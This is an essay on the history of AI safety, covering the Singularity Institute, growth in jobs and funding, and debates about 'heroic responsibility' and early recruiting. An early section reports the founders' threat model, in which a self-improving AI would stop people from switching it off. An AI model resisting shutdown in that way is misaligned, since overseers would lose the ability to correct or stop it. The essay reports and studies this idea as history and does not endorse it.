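# How AI safety changed from a personal mission to save the world into a profession

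## From a handful of people to a field of paid jobs

AI safety is work meant to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. It includes technical research, such as testing whether an AI system will deceive its overseers, and policy, from company rules to treaties. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, uses the term in this sense, but employers often use it more broadly. In autumn 2026 the head of LinkedIn announced that vacancies connected with AI safety had risen 91% in a year. *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, lists a Google strategist for child and family safety among its examples. Jobs like that one have little to do with the survival of humanity, which was the concern of the first people in the field.

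They reasoned that designing an AI is itself a task for intelligence, so a machine that became better at it than its designers could improve itself, and the improved version could do the same again. According to the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), this loop could quickly produce machines vastly more intelligent than people. Intelligence does not bring human values with it, so such a machine could pursue an objective that leaves no room for people. Whatever its objective, it would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it could achieve very little once off. If all this is right, humanity may not get a second try, and the safety work has to be done before the machine is built.

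The economist Robin Hanson disagreed, and spent the end of 2008 arguing the point in public with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the Institute's founders. Hanson doubted that a single system could race ahead of the rest of the world, and expected improvement to come from many places at once. That disagreement still matters, but the worry has since spread widely. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most capable systems.

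### The early circle

The first organisation was the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky, then twenty years old, founded in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its official purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Protecting people from AI was at most a secondary aim. Earlier that year, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) had named nanotechnology as the invention most likely to wipe out the human race. His remedy was for somebody to build a "seed AI", a program able to redesign itself until it surpassed human intelligence, before nanotechnological weapons arrived. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Over the next few years he realised that a superhuman machine would not necessarily follow human morality, and he came to see AI itself as the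 danger.

The rationalists are the community that formed around Yudkowsky's later writing. Hanson started a blog called Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky used it to publish the Sequences, a long series of essays on how to think clearly. In February 2009 he moved the project to its own site, LessWrong. Readers who came for the essays on probability and self-deception also found an argument that AI might kill everyone.

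Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with money and careers, has different roots. It took shape in Oxford, around a group of people who pledged part of their income to effective charities, and in the United States, around the charity evaluator GiveWell. Its members saw AI as one cause among several, alongside malaria and factory farming. AI appealed to those who gave weight to future generations, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever existing.

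The two communities shared many members, but EA money did not follow at once. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. The institute was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an entry on the movement's own EA Forum, it had received more than $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and a foundation, is now called Coefficient Giving.

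### From 2000 to 2026

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, divides the joint history of EA and AI safety into three waves. The division is very stylised, as he says himself, but it helps to keep the dates in order.

Ngo labels the first wave, from about 2005 to 2013, "orientation", when people were mostly working out what to believe. In 2005 the Singularity Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The first Singularity Summit, a public conference, took place at Stanford in 2006. LessWrong followed in 2009. In January 2013 the Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It had just sold the conference and decided to concentrate on mathematical research.

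During the second wave, "mobilization", people began trying to have large effects. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and OpenAI started at the end of 2015. Google DeepMind, another AI developer, gained a safety team in the same period. Several organizations that later employed or trained people in the field started in 2021, including the AI company Anthropic, the research group Redwood Research and the fellowship programme MATS.

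In the third wave, AI safety began to matter to the wider world. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder had been one of EA's biggest donors. Open letters and government summits on AI safety came in 2023, and Britain set up a state institute to test AI models. In April 2024 the Future of Humanity Institute closed. Around the same time, MIRI turned towards policy and public communication because it had become convinced that further AI development would lead to human extinction by default. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, took that message to general readers in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 2026 the field's largest funder was on course to commit more than a billion dollars that year.

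Ngo starts the first wave in 2005, a date he calls "a little arbitrary", which leaves out the five years when the Singularity Institute was aiming to build the AI itself. His waves also track ambition rather than employment. The number of people with jobs in technical AI safety grew slowly from 2010 to 2020 and quickly after that, so most of the second wave was over before there were many jobs to apply for.

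### Counting the people and the money

In his plan of January 2000, Yudkowsky expected the future institute to employ "one or two full-time developers" at first, and a couple of dozen people once it found a major sponsor. The most recent detailed count of the whole field, Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025), puts the total at about 1,100 people.

| Year | People working full time | Basis |
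|---|---|---|
| 2000 | One or two | Yudkowsky's plan for the Institute's first staff |
| 2017 | A few dozen | Estimate cited by 80,000 Hours |
| 2022 | About 400 | McAleese's earlier count |
| 2025 | About 1,100 | McAleese's updated count |

The figure for 2000 is a hoped-for number for one organisation, while the others are estimates for a field, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The increase is too large for this difference to matter much.

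McAleese listed organisations using web searches and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated how many full-time-equivalent staff each had working on AI safety (two half-time staff count as one). His total was roughly 600 in technical research, spread over some 70 organisations, and roughly 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The technical side had been growing by about 21% a year.

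McAleese counted people at organisations he could identify as doing AI safety. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in Berkeley, objected that much of the work happens in places that do not use the label, especially in academia, and that the list left out many Chinese groups. The researcher also said the Berkeley group had about 18 technical staff, where McAleese had listed 10. Other errors made the count too high. A member of a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant, and the table of technical organisations lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. McAleese accepted the main criticism. The Berkeley researcher expected the omissions to outweigh the excess, which seems right. Since the count is also more than a year old, the true number at the end of 2026 is probably well above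 1,100, though it is hard to say by how much.

AI safety is still a small field compared with the AI industry. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated how many safety staff the leading AI companies employ and concluded that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

Money has grown faster than staff. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI grantmaking reported commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people for the field), with over $1 billion expected in 2026. By comparison, in the Singularity Institute's big fundraiser in the winter of 2005–06, the investor Peter Thiel matched other people's gifts up to $100,000.

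The billion dollars is a sum of commitments, which can cover several years of spending, and a few very large grants make up a good part of it, including $160 million for one new research organisation. It also counts only one funder's money. The table of funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) adds up to about $1.85 billion of expected giving in 2026, though some money is counted twice because one funder passes it to another. More than half of that total comes from Coefficient Giving, so the field depends heavily on one funder.

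### What would make it a profession

In a profession, practitioners earn a living from the work, the jobs have names and recognised duties, newcomers have standard ways in, and practitioners broadly agree on what good work looks like. This test is useful because an outsider can apply it and because it doesn't count every paid activity as a profession.

AI safety now pays well enough to count as a profession. At the top end, Anthropic (2026) advertised research residencies lasting six weeks to six months at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, open to professors, company founders and senior engineers with no background in machine learning. Most jobs pay less, and research usually pays better than fieldbuilding, but few people in the field now need to treat their work as a sacrifice. The field also has distinct, named roles. *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, from 80,000 Hours,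 offers separate guides to technical research, governance and policy, fieldbuilding, security and hardware.

Researchers have many ways into the field. The usual one is a fellowship, a fixed-term and usually paid programme in which a newcomer does a project under a mentor. Two organisations that run such programmes estimated that around 2,000 research fellows would train in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. That is nearly twice the number of people McAleese found working in the entire field a year earlier. The organisations estimated that only about 300 fellows would train for work other than research, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that fieldbuilding has no standard pipeline. The routes are established enough that cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programmes with the months in which applications open. It also notes that most do not require a doctorate.

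AI safety is least like an established profession in how little its members agree on what counts as good work. AI safety papers now appear regularly at the main machine-learning conferences, where reviewers can judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion, but nobody needs a licence to practise. More seriously, people in the field disagree about whether whole lines of work help or do damage, a kind of dispute that is rare among, for example, cancer researchers. Some think the field's effect so far has been mostly negative, for instance because it drew attention to how profitable AI could be and so sped up the race to build it. In 2026 the organisers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large AI safety funder, invited nine outside organisations to give opinions on disputed grants. Manifund puts the number of proposals sent to them at between 30 and 35, and the dispute in each case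 was over the balance of good and harm.

So the field has most of a profession's outward features and only part of the agreement that usually goes with them. The early circle had almost none of either, but many of its members believed in heroic responsibility, the idea that you answer for an outcome whatever your role, so handing the problem to somebody else never ends your duty. That belief raises three questions now that the work comes with salaries and job titles.

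The first question is whether people who can make a good living from AI safety still do it for the reason the founders did, and how having or lacking that motivation affects them. The mission has clearly not disappeared. 80,000 Hours names sincere dedication to AI safety as the one trait that successful fieldbuilders share, whereas most careers services don't describe jobs in those terms.

The shift to paid jobs may also have reduced the sense of urgency. Yudkowsky gave himself ten years at most. A person building a career has reasons to plan further ahead, and organisations with payrolls and reputations have reasons to be careful. But money and institutions don't always slow things down. Coefficient Giving recently approved a $10 million grant twelve days after the first conversation about it.

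The third question, about independent judgment, may be the hardest for an outsider to answer. Anyone who wanted to work on the problem in 2000 had to decide what the problem was, because there was hardly anybody to ask. A newcomer in 2026 can pick a role from a list, apply to a programme whose mentors propose the topics, and go on to a job funded by one of a few funders. That person may well know far more than the founders did, but may never have had to work out whether the roles on the list are the right ones.

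## What heroic responsibility asks of a person

The phrase "heroic responsibility" comes from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a novel Yudkowsky published free online in instalments between 2010 and 2015. Its Harry grew up with science and tries to apply it to magic. Yudkowsky meant the book to teach real-world reasoning as well as to entertain. It brought many readers to LessWrong, and some of them started reading the Sequences while waiting for the next chapter.

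Chapter 75 of the novel gave the attitude its name, and arguments about it usually start there, but the attitude is older. LessWrong's *Heroic Responsibility* page, which collects about forty posts, includes several essays that Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, such as "Shut up and do the impossible!"

### Harry and Hermione

Bullies at Hogwarts, Harry's school, have been attacking other pupils, and Harry has stepped in himself, theatrically. His friend Hermione says she would have done the responsible thing and told Professor McGonagall, then let her take care of it. Harry replies that this is what someone playing the role of a responsible girl would do. In the passage that LessWrong quotes, he tells her that with heroic responsibility "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". If Hermione tells McGonagall and the attacks go on, Hermione has failed, because her job isn't done until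 the other girls are permanently safe. Following the school rules is no excuse, and neither is someone else being in charge or having tried her best.

Harry's speech contains an argument that starts from what Hermione wants. Reporting the bullies is enough if she wants to have behaved properly, but if she wants the other girls not to get hurt, it helps only if it works. McGonagall may be busy, or doubt the story, or hand out a punishment that just teaches the bullies to avoid being seen. The girls would then still get hurt, whoever was to blame. Telling a teacher is therefore a tactic, and Hermione should judge it by its chance of success. She can hand the task to a teacher, but that doesn't mean she has done enough, so she has to find out whether it worked and try something else if it didn't.

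The two kinds of duty start out looking much the same and come apart when something goes wrong:

| What happens | Under ordinary duty | Under heroic responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Hermione learns of the bullying | She tells McGonagall | She works out who is best placed to stop it, which may well be McGonagall, and tells her |
| McGonagall acts and the bullying seems to stop | Hermione's part was already over | Hermione checks that it really has stopped, and then her part is over |
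| The bullies carry on out of sight | The failure is McGonagall's | Hermione goes back with evidence, or brings in the prefects |
| Nobody in authority will act | Hermione did what she could | Hermione looks for a way that doesn't depend on them |

The right-hand column is much less dramatic than Harry's speech. In a 2014 LessWrong discussion, a reader who disliked the whole idea proposed a plan that seemed better than Harry's: tell McGonagall, monitor the situation, and escalate if the bullying continues. Another reader answered that this was an excellent example of heroic responsibility, because ordinary responsibility would have stopped after telling McGonagall, if it got that far. The critic still had a point, because many people who are told to get the job done no matter what will hear that they should do it all themselves, and will work harder rather than think about who could do it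 better.

The critic also thought that determination was the wrong thing to teach, citing the child abuse scandal at Penn State University. A member of the football coaching staff there witnessed abuse and reported it to his superiors, and when little came of the report he did nothing more. He hardly needed to be told that abuse was serious, but according to the critic he lacked a sense of when an institution is likely to fail, in this case because the accused man had high status in it. This seems right but incomplete. Someone who thinks his duty ended with the report has little reason to ask whether the institution is failing, and heroic responsibility gives him one.

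Harry's claim about fault is harder to defend. Suppose that Hermione and McGonagall could each have stopped the bullying alone, and neither did. Game theory has a standard way of dividing a joint result, the Shapley value, which averages how much each person adds over every possible order in which they could join in. Here whoever joins first adds everything and the other adds nothing, so each is responsible for half. Under Harry's rule each is responsible for the whole, so the shares add up to twice the total. In a LessWrong debate in November 2025, a participant used the Shapley value to argue that heroic responsibility is inaccurate as a belief about who deserves the blame, but can still be useful as a way of deciding what to do, because fewer things get missed in a group where everybody acts as if the others might fail.

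Yudkowsky seems to have known where the belief about blame can lead. Hermione dies later in HPMOR, and in *Chapter 91* a teacher, Severus Snape, asks Harry whether he means to declare his life a ruin with nothing left in it but vengeance, and Harry says no.

### How much are you responsible for?

The debate of November 2025 began when John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, noticed that LessWrong had no post explaining heroic responsibility to outsiders, and wrote one. His rule is that if nobody else is actually going to solve a problem, it's your job to make sure that it gets solved, whoever has the job on paper. He asks the reader to imagine owning a car dealership. A customer has bought a car with a faulty part, and the sales department passes the complaint to legal, which passes it to the garage, which passes it back to legal, which tries finance. Since no department will deal with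 it, the owner has to. The owner also hired Bob to send out advertisements, and because Bob doesn't always send them, the owner has to make sure that he does. When the owner replaces Bob with an agency, the agency's departments start passing the problem around too, and the owner has to chase them through a bureaucracy that the owner doesn't control.

On this account you are responsible for every part of a task that you own. Several readers objected that this wasn't heroic, since an owner who lets complaints go round in circles loses money. One of them suggested that a better example would be an intern in the legal department who sees the complaint going round, visits the department heads, and gets them to decide who will deal with it, if necessary by letting them think it was their own idea. The same reader mentioned E. D. Morel, a clerk at a British shipping company in the 1890s, who noticed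 that his firm's ships carried guns and manacles to the Congo and came back with rubber. He worked out that people there were being robbed at gunpoint, and set about stopping it. Nobody had given him that job or would have blamed him for sticking to his paperwork, but he chose to take responsibility for it.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, pointed out that Wentworth's rule could make you responsible for every problem that nobody else will solve. There are countless such problems, and it would be absurd for all of them to be your job. He asked what the rule really meant, and suggested it might mean working on whatever does the most good per hour, or whatever you are better at than other people. But effective altruists already give that advice, and he couldn't see what was heroic about it.

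The replies narrowed the rule. According to one, heroic responsibility means taking on every part of the problems you have accepted, but you don't have to accept every problem. According to another, you choose it yourself, and nobody can assign it to you. If you decline, the work may not get done, but you haven't failed in a duty.

The chapter supports the narrower rule. Harry and Hermione agree from the start that they should protect the victims, and they argue only about how much that requires. Harry's "no matter what" is about how far to go with a job, not which jobs to accept. Some readers defend the unlimited version. In the 2014 discussion, one argued that heroic responsibility only works if it covers everything, because a person who feels answerable for one patient and nothing else will wreck the ward for that patient's sake. That is a real danger, but you can avoid it by counting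 the harm you do elsewhere, without taking the blame for every war and disease.

The unlimited version can also do harm in private life. A participant in the 2025 debate described a friend who made credible threats of suicide and said it would be the participant's fault if her life was ruined. The idea of heroic responsibility made this much worse, and the only way out was to decide that the friend had to fix her own life. Someone objected that responsibility is hardly heroic when another person forces it on you. The participant replied that Harry allows no excuses, so "my friend is pushing this onto me" can't be one either. You can refuse responsibility in such a case only if heroic responsibility is something you choose, rather than something that covers everything.

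For the people in the early AI safety circle, though, the difference between choosing a task and being responsible for everything was smaller than it sounds. They had chosen to keep humanity from dying out, and almost anything might affect that, including which theorem to prove next, how to raise money, and whether a rival laboratory was being careless. The definition also gave them no reason to think this was the right task. Their reason was a separate argument about machines that improve themselves, which Hanson could reject without being any less responsible than Yudkowsky.

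### The nurse and the hospital

Most people work in organisations that depend on everybody keeping to a role. Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, then a new intensive-care nurse, raised this point in October 2014 in a post that drew more than 200 comments. She quoted the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's account of his time as a hospital intern. In his example, an intern sees an odd test result and asks a specialist, who has never met the patient and orders a scan. A technician does the scan, hardly knowing why, and produces a number. A second specialist names a drug, a pharmacist works out the dose, and a nurse who has heard none of this gives it to the patient, who gets better. Nobody in the chain understands the whole case. Alexander concluded that a good intern gives up some delusions of heroism and becomes a well-functioning gear in a large machine.

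Dixon-Luinenburg predicted that if average people in average conditions took up heroic responsibility, they would get in each other's way and 99% of them would quit within a year. For example, one of her own patients weighed 600 pounds and was in heart failure. The drugs had stopped working, and he was finding it harder and harder to breathe. Normally he would have gone on a ventilator around the third day, but that would probably have kept him in hospital for six months with a hole cut in his windpipe, so the doctor had good reason to put it off. A nurse determined to get the job done no matter what might have fought the doctor over that decision.

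Other commenters added that a hospital has to know who is responsible for what. If everyone must catch everyone else's mistakes, it is hard to blame Alice for one without also blaming Bob, Carol and Dan for not noticing it. A programmer said that in software the "heroically responsible" developer is usually the new hire who wants to switch everything to another programming language and hasn't noticed how much depends on the current one.

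Defenders of the idea replied that institutions are among the resources a responsible person uses. A nurse doesn't grow her own wheat to make sure she has bread, because she can use the time better caring for patients. If the hospital mostly works, caring about patients means helping it to work, and stepping outside your role only when you have good evidence that it has failed. Yudkowsky answered with the example of his partner, who suffered from winter depression and hadn't been helped enough by the light boxes sold as a treatment. She was spending the winter in Chile, and he had ordered 25 LED bulbs from China to build her an artificial sky before she came back. Huge numbers of people have the same condition, he wrote, but he didn't see them doing either of these things. He supposed that after trying the standard light box, some part of them felt they had done enough.

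These replies show that heroic responsibility needn't mean second-guessing every colleague. But they also require good judgement about when to trust a system, and the people who most need that judgement may lack it. Yudkowsky's example is also an easy one, because nobody else was in charge of his partner's ceiling, and if the lights had failed he would only have lost some money. An intensive-care unit is a much harder place to experiment. Dixon-Luinenburg never concluded that the idea was wrong. She said that it had become part of her values and that she would probably leave nursing. But she didn't plan to tell the other nurses about it, because she expected them to feel looked down on, or to accept it and burn out.

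One commenter noticed that the nurse's work differs from Yudkowsky's because patients need care every day, while a technology that made the world safe would only have to be invented once. This difference may matter more than anyone's temperament. An all-out effort makes more sense when the job has an end, and the early AI safety circle believed that theirs did. Someone who tests AI models for a living, one release after another, is in a position more like the nurse's.

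It also matters how many other people are trying. In *Does Somebody Have To, and Will Somebody Else*, a speech written for a rationalist winter gathering, Crossman takes issue with a line that rationalists like to quote: "Somebody has to and no one else will." Crossman admires people who act on it, but wants them to check first that both halves are true. Often nobody has to, because the stakes are as low as a badly organised book review. Often somebody else will, too. At least one rationalist had recently volunteered to catch dysentery for a medical trial, and if the volunteers had refused, others would have come forward. In 2000 it was reasonable to believe that no one else would work on making superhuman AI safe. More than a thousand people now do so full time, so a newcomer has to find out which parts of the problem no one else will work on. People also disagree about whether those who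 feel this kind of responsibility take on more than they can manage, as one critic argued in a 2025 comment on kuhanj's *taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*.

### People who would rather help a hero

A few months after the nursing discussion, Dixon-Luinenburg made a more personal objection in *The Importance of Sidekicks* (2015). At a session at the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that taught rationalist techniques, the speaker had talked about having an "aura of destiny", which meant something like seeing yourself as you will be in 25 years, once you have saved the world. Dixon-Luinenburg couldn't do it. She wasn't ambitious and found it hard to want to be. Then a friend suggested that she could be like Samwise, the loyal companion in *The Lord of the Rings* without whom the hero, Frodo, would have failed. That role fitted her. If somebody convinced her that their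 work was valuable and that they were the right person to do it, she would make sure they succeeded.

She suspected that the rationalists' emphasis on heroes drove away people like her. She had thought about leaving herself, after being told in effect that she wasn't good enough and owed it to the world to become ambitious. She thought this was unkind and mistaken, because capable helpers were even scarcer than heroes. Yudkowsky agreed in the comments, apologised for any part he had played in making people focus too much on heroes, and said that each hero needs a lot of non-heroes.

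A sidekick still takes on more than ordinary duty. Another member of the community, Sarah Constantin, pointed out that Samwise isn't blindly loyal. He stands up to Frodo, and keeps the mission going even when Frodo is ruining it. So a good sidekick takes responsibility for the whole task and leaves only the choice of task to someone else. Most jobs in a mature field divide the work in roughly this way, with the funder or research lead choosing the task. This suits people who don't want to lead, but if the leader chooses badly, a whole team may put its skill into the wrong task.

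A commenter on the same post suggested that a cause with only one supporter needs a hero. If only one person in the Shire cares about destroying the ring, that person should be a Frodo, because a Samwise would look for a hero to follow and might settle for a lesser mission. A community that already works will do better with a few effective heroes and plenty of helpers than with a crowd of heroes. The commenter proposed measuring a community's health by its number of well-integrated sidekicks. By that measure, AI safety was in poor health in 2000, when there was hardly anyone to follow, and has improved much since.

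### When the hero is wrong

A person can take heroic responsibility for a good goal or a bad one. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* (2025), by a LessWrong member who writes as Dumbledore's Army, illustrates this with contrasting examples. Martin Luther King could have decided that he was the minister of one church and that a national movement was someone else's job, and Osama bin Laden could have decided the same about global jihad, but both took the job on themselves. Campaigners who set out to get more homes built take heroic responsibility, and so do neighbours who will do whatever it takes to block a development. Dumbledore's Army asks readers to look at the goal before they cheer on the person pursuing it.

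One reader replied that acting on your beliefs is still a sign of moral strength, although you can also be to blame for not checking that they are right. That seems fair as a judgement of character, but it doesn't help the people harmed when the beliefs are wrong. A commenter had already warned in 2012 that if many people take heroic responsibility for their own values, the few with destructive values could do more damage than the rest can repair, because destroying is easier than helping. Somebody answered that people can't avoid relying on individual judgement, since even deciding to follow a strict code means judging that the code is best.

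Wei Dai later extended that 2012 comment from people with bad values to people with biased beliefs. Several companies, he observed, are racing to build superhuman AI without the consent of the people it will affect, and each thinks or says that it is justified because it is trying to save the world. If Sam Altman believed that OpenAI's board stood in the way of his mission when it tried to dismiss him as chief executive in 2023, heroic responsibility would seem to have justified his fighting back, or even required it. Wei Dai acknowledged that the idea, or something like it, could have arisen in these companies without Yudkowsky's influence. But people are bad at noticing their own biases, and he thought it irresponsible to spread a rule that works only for those who are good at it.

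His critics doubted that the heads of AI companies act from heroic responsibility. One thought that Altman mainly wanted power. This critic said that people who feel responsible for a problem keep working on it after most others have given up, and turn down money and prestige that don't help to solve it, while people who want power change causes when the fashion changes. Others said that any founder would fight to keep his company, whether or not he had a theory about saving the world. They also said that Yudkowsky insists in his fiction and essays on moral limits that hold even when the stakes are enormous, so anyone who cheats or seizes control in the name of heroic responsibility has misunderstood it.

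The critics have the stronger argument about the companies. There is little evidence that the companies' leaders got their motives from this idea, and money would explain much of the race without it. The reply about moral limits is weaker, because those limits are in Yudkowsky's other writing, while in the passage people usually quote, Hermione is told to do "whatever it takes". Wei Dai would rather rely on norms and institutions such as informed consent, company boards and the separation of powers, which don't require any one person to be free of bias. Someone who believes that everyone will die if he fails has a strong reason to override a board that tries to stop him, and a community that admires him for taking responsibility will find it awkward to object.

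Wei Dai's other argument was about Yudkowsky, who came up with heroic responsibility and was also the original proponent of building a friendly AI that would take over the world and make it safe. If heroic responsibility is sound and Yudkowsky misapplied it, Wei Dai wrote, somebody should work out what went wrong before recommending it to others. One reply was that building an AI was not an obvious route to wealth or status in those years, so it was less likely to attract or corrupt people who wanted power. The same participant thought that power over one narrow thing damages a person's judgement less than power that can be used to get anything. An example of someone with narrow power was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

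That may clear Yudkowsky of wanting power, but sincere people make mistakes too. In 2000 he planned a seed AI as a defence against nanotechnology, and he later realised that the AI would itself be dangerous. He didn't name heroic responsibility until about a decade after he wrote the plan, but he was already acting in its spirit by making it his job to deal with a threat that nobody else was dealing with. By his own later reasoning, carrying out the plan on schedule might have killed everyone.

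## How the Singularity Institute chose its people, 2000 to 2013

Yudkowsky's plan of January 2000 left him with an enormous task and almost nobody to help him. The Singularity Institute advertised for help several times over the next thirteen years. Its recruiting pages, and readers' arguments about them, are good evidence of whom it wanted, what it offered, and who decided not to apply.

### Looking for a founder

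Yudkowsky originally planned to publish the core design of the seed AI as open-source software, which anyone may use and improve, and to let an industry grow up around it. He thought a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget to build. Companies would adopt the software because it made programming cheaper, and the project would get their improvements back. After the Institute opened in July 2000, he added a note saying that much of this plan was obsolete. He now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources, so a private research team would design it.

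The change made the choice of people more important. An open-source project can take contributions from thousands of strangers and discard the bad ones, but a private team has to rely on the few people it hires.

Yudkowsky believed that the research itself would require more genius than any single breakthrough in history had required. He hoped to supply it himself, and the plan didn't depend on finding anyone else who could. If more talent turned up, he expected it to come from cognitive science or programming, because he thought old ideas had crippled academic AI.

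He needed someone to run the organisation, file its tax returns, telephone foundations and talk to journalists. He was extremely reluctant to do this himself, because founders have a well-known set of personality traits "and they are not mine". He asked readers to get in touch if they had, or knew someone with, energy, charisma, high intelligence, organisational talent and dedication to the cause, and promised to consider imperfect candidates.

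Yudkowsky guessed that the work would take about $100,000 to start, and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. That would pay for two developers, one to write a new programming language called Flare and Yudkowsky to work on the AI. If there was no money, he knew of three people who might volunteer part time.

In his advice on staffing in 2000, Yudkowsky didn't object to heroism, but he thought a good plan should rarely depend on it. This is surprising, because he later wrote the best-known defence of heroic responsibility. He distinguished a "solid" operation, which needs a normal amount of effort from its staff, from a "shoestring" operation, which relies on willpower to make up for missing resources. He wrote that a plan is solid if it assumes people will give half of their greatest possible effort, shoestring if it assumes 90%, and unworkable if it assumes 100%. Shoestring operations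 burn people out and have nothing in reserve when something goes wrong. He was more impressed by a planner who made 16-hour days unnecessary than by someone willing to work them.

He made one exception, for brilliance, because he thought the project needed it. He asked people for only an ordinary amount of effort, but they had to be exceptionally able. His next appeal for staff was mostly about ability.

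### Seed AI programmers

Around 2002 Yudkowsky wrote a page called "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer". Seven years later it was still putting people off. Several of them talked about it on LessWrong in late 2009, under *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, a recruiting post by Anna Salamon, who worked at the Institute. (SIAI stands for Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, its full name at the time.)

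One reader remembered several pages about how the best programmers in the world might not be good enough, followed by a remark that the team would probably work in Java, a common commercial programming language. Another said this was like announcing a project to build a time machine and adding that the supplies would come from Target. Others took the page more seriously. One thought it gave the impression that the Institute had a use only for donors and programmers, and that anyone who wasn't a genius could either give money or try for one of a few places for lesser programmers. Another always thought of Reid Barton when reading it, who had won four gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but supposed that the real minimum was lower.

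Yudkowsky replied that the page was for people who wanted to be on the "Final Programming Team of the End of the World", not for everyone who wanted to work at the Institute. He agreed that it needed updating and said he hadn't looked at it for a long time. A reader answered that almost everyone he had discussed the matter with outside the Institute had made the same mistake.

The standard was high because, if one error in the goals of a self-improving machine could kill everyone, a programmer who is merely good adds danger as well as labour. Nobody was already trained for the work, so Yudkowsky looked for signs of talent and fast learning instead. He told LessWrong readers that mentioning the Mathematical Olympiad would help to get his attention. In *Above-Average AI Scientists* he recalled a pleasant man who was eager to start on Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for AI that reliably does what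 is good for people. Yudkowsky had trouble explaining to him that he "didn't have a hope". The man objected that if a master's degree in chemistry wasn't enough, Yudkowsky would have little luck finding anyone to help, a view the Institute nearly came to share by 2012.

It's hard to say how many people the page discouraged from applying, but it was probably more than the 2009 thread suggests. The readers who complained there had stayed interested, and at least one of them had just applied anyway. Anyone who read the page in 2002 and went off to do something else wouldn't have been in the discussion. Some of those people may have been right to think that the job wasn't for them.

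### The Visiting Fellows

Salamon wrote her post to try to get such people back. In the summer of 2009, fifteen LessWrong readers had lived together in a house in Santa Clara, south of San Francisco, and worked on projects for the Institute. Salamon now made this a continuous programme. She wanted people who got things done, seriously tried to be rational, and were passionate about reducing the risk of human extinction. Brilliance at mathematics or philosophy was optional, as were more than a dozen other qualities, including management experience, an interest in other people, legal training, skill at building websites, and being different from the typical LessWrong reader in a way that might help the group notice what it was missing.

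Salamon knew of more than one brilliant person who hadn't written to the Institute for fear of not being good enough. "That kind of timidity destroys the world, by failing to save it," she wrote. She was applying heroic responsibility to job applications, judging modesty by what it might lead to. She also had a practical argument that holds even if the world isn't at stake. Reading one more application takes the Institute little effort compared with the harm of missing a capable person, so applicants should leave it to the Institute to reject them.

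Applicants only had to send one email. Salamon said in the comments that nineteen people had written, and apologised for not having answered many of them. The Institute covered room and board, and airfare for those who needed it, but paid no other stipend. Those terms suited students, people between jobs, and anyone who could take a long holiday, but were much harder for someone with rent to pay or children to look after.

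A Swedish software developer had spent five weeks of his holiday in the house that summer. He had worried that he wouldn't be talented enough. He worked on the website for the Singularity Summit and on a tool for putting probabilities on future events, wrote papers with two of the Institute's researchers, and played games. By the time of Salamon's post he was back in the house and seemed to have found a programming job nearby, so that he could donate part of his pay and keep helping with projects. He most regretted having read the site for so long before getting in touch.

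In 2009, when the field had little resembling a careers service, an eighteen-year-old high school dropout asked in the comments what he should learn to be of use. Salamon told him to practise weighing evidence and to study mathematics, physics, programming or perhaps analytic philosophy. She also told him to learn to deal with people, keep track of details, and exercise. But she warned him not to rely on this general advice and asked him to email her about his own situation, because people seemed to choose better when they talked their plans over with others.

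*Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010) made an even broader appeal. Visits could last from a week to three months, and the post told readers "Don't be intimidated". It argued that so few people were working to prevent human extinction that "it's actually plausible that you can tip the balance".

One reader, who had taught high school mathematics, warned that competition winners often attempt only the problems they are confident they can solve. Another asked how the Institute could be confident of doing any good. Somebody replied that nothing could guarantee a good outcome, but it would come only by luck unless someone took responsibility, "and no-one else comes close to doing that". The reply gave a reason for someone to take on the problem, but no evidence that the Institute was doing it well.

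### What the Institute paid

In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell interviewed several of the staff. His notes, Karnofsky (2011), give approximate salaries for the four full-time employees:

| Employee | Salary per year |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | $80,000 |
| Michael Vassar | $60,000 |
| Amy Willey, chief operating officer | $50,000 |
| Anna Salamon | $36,000 |

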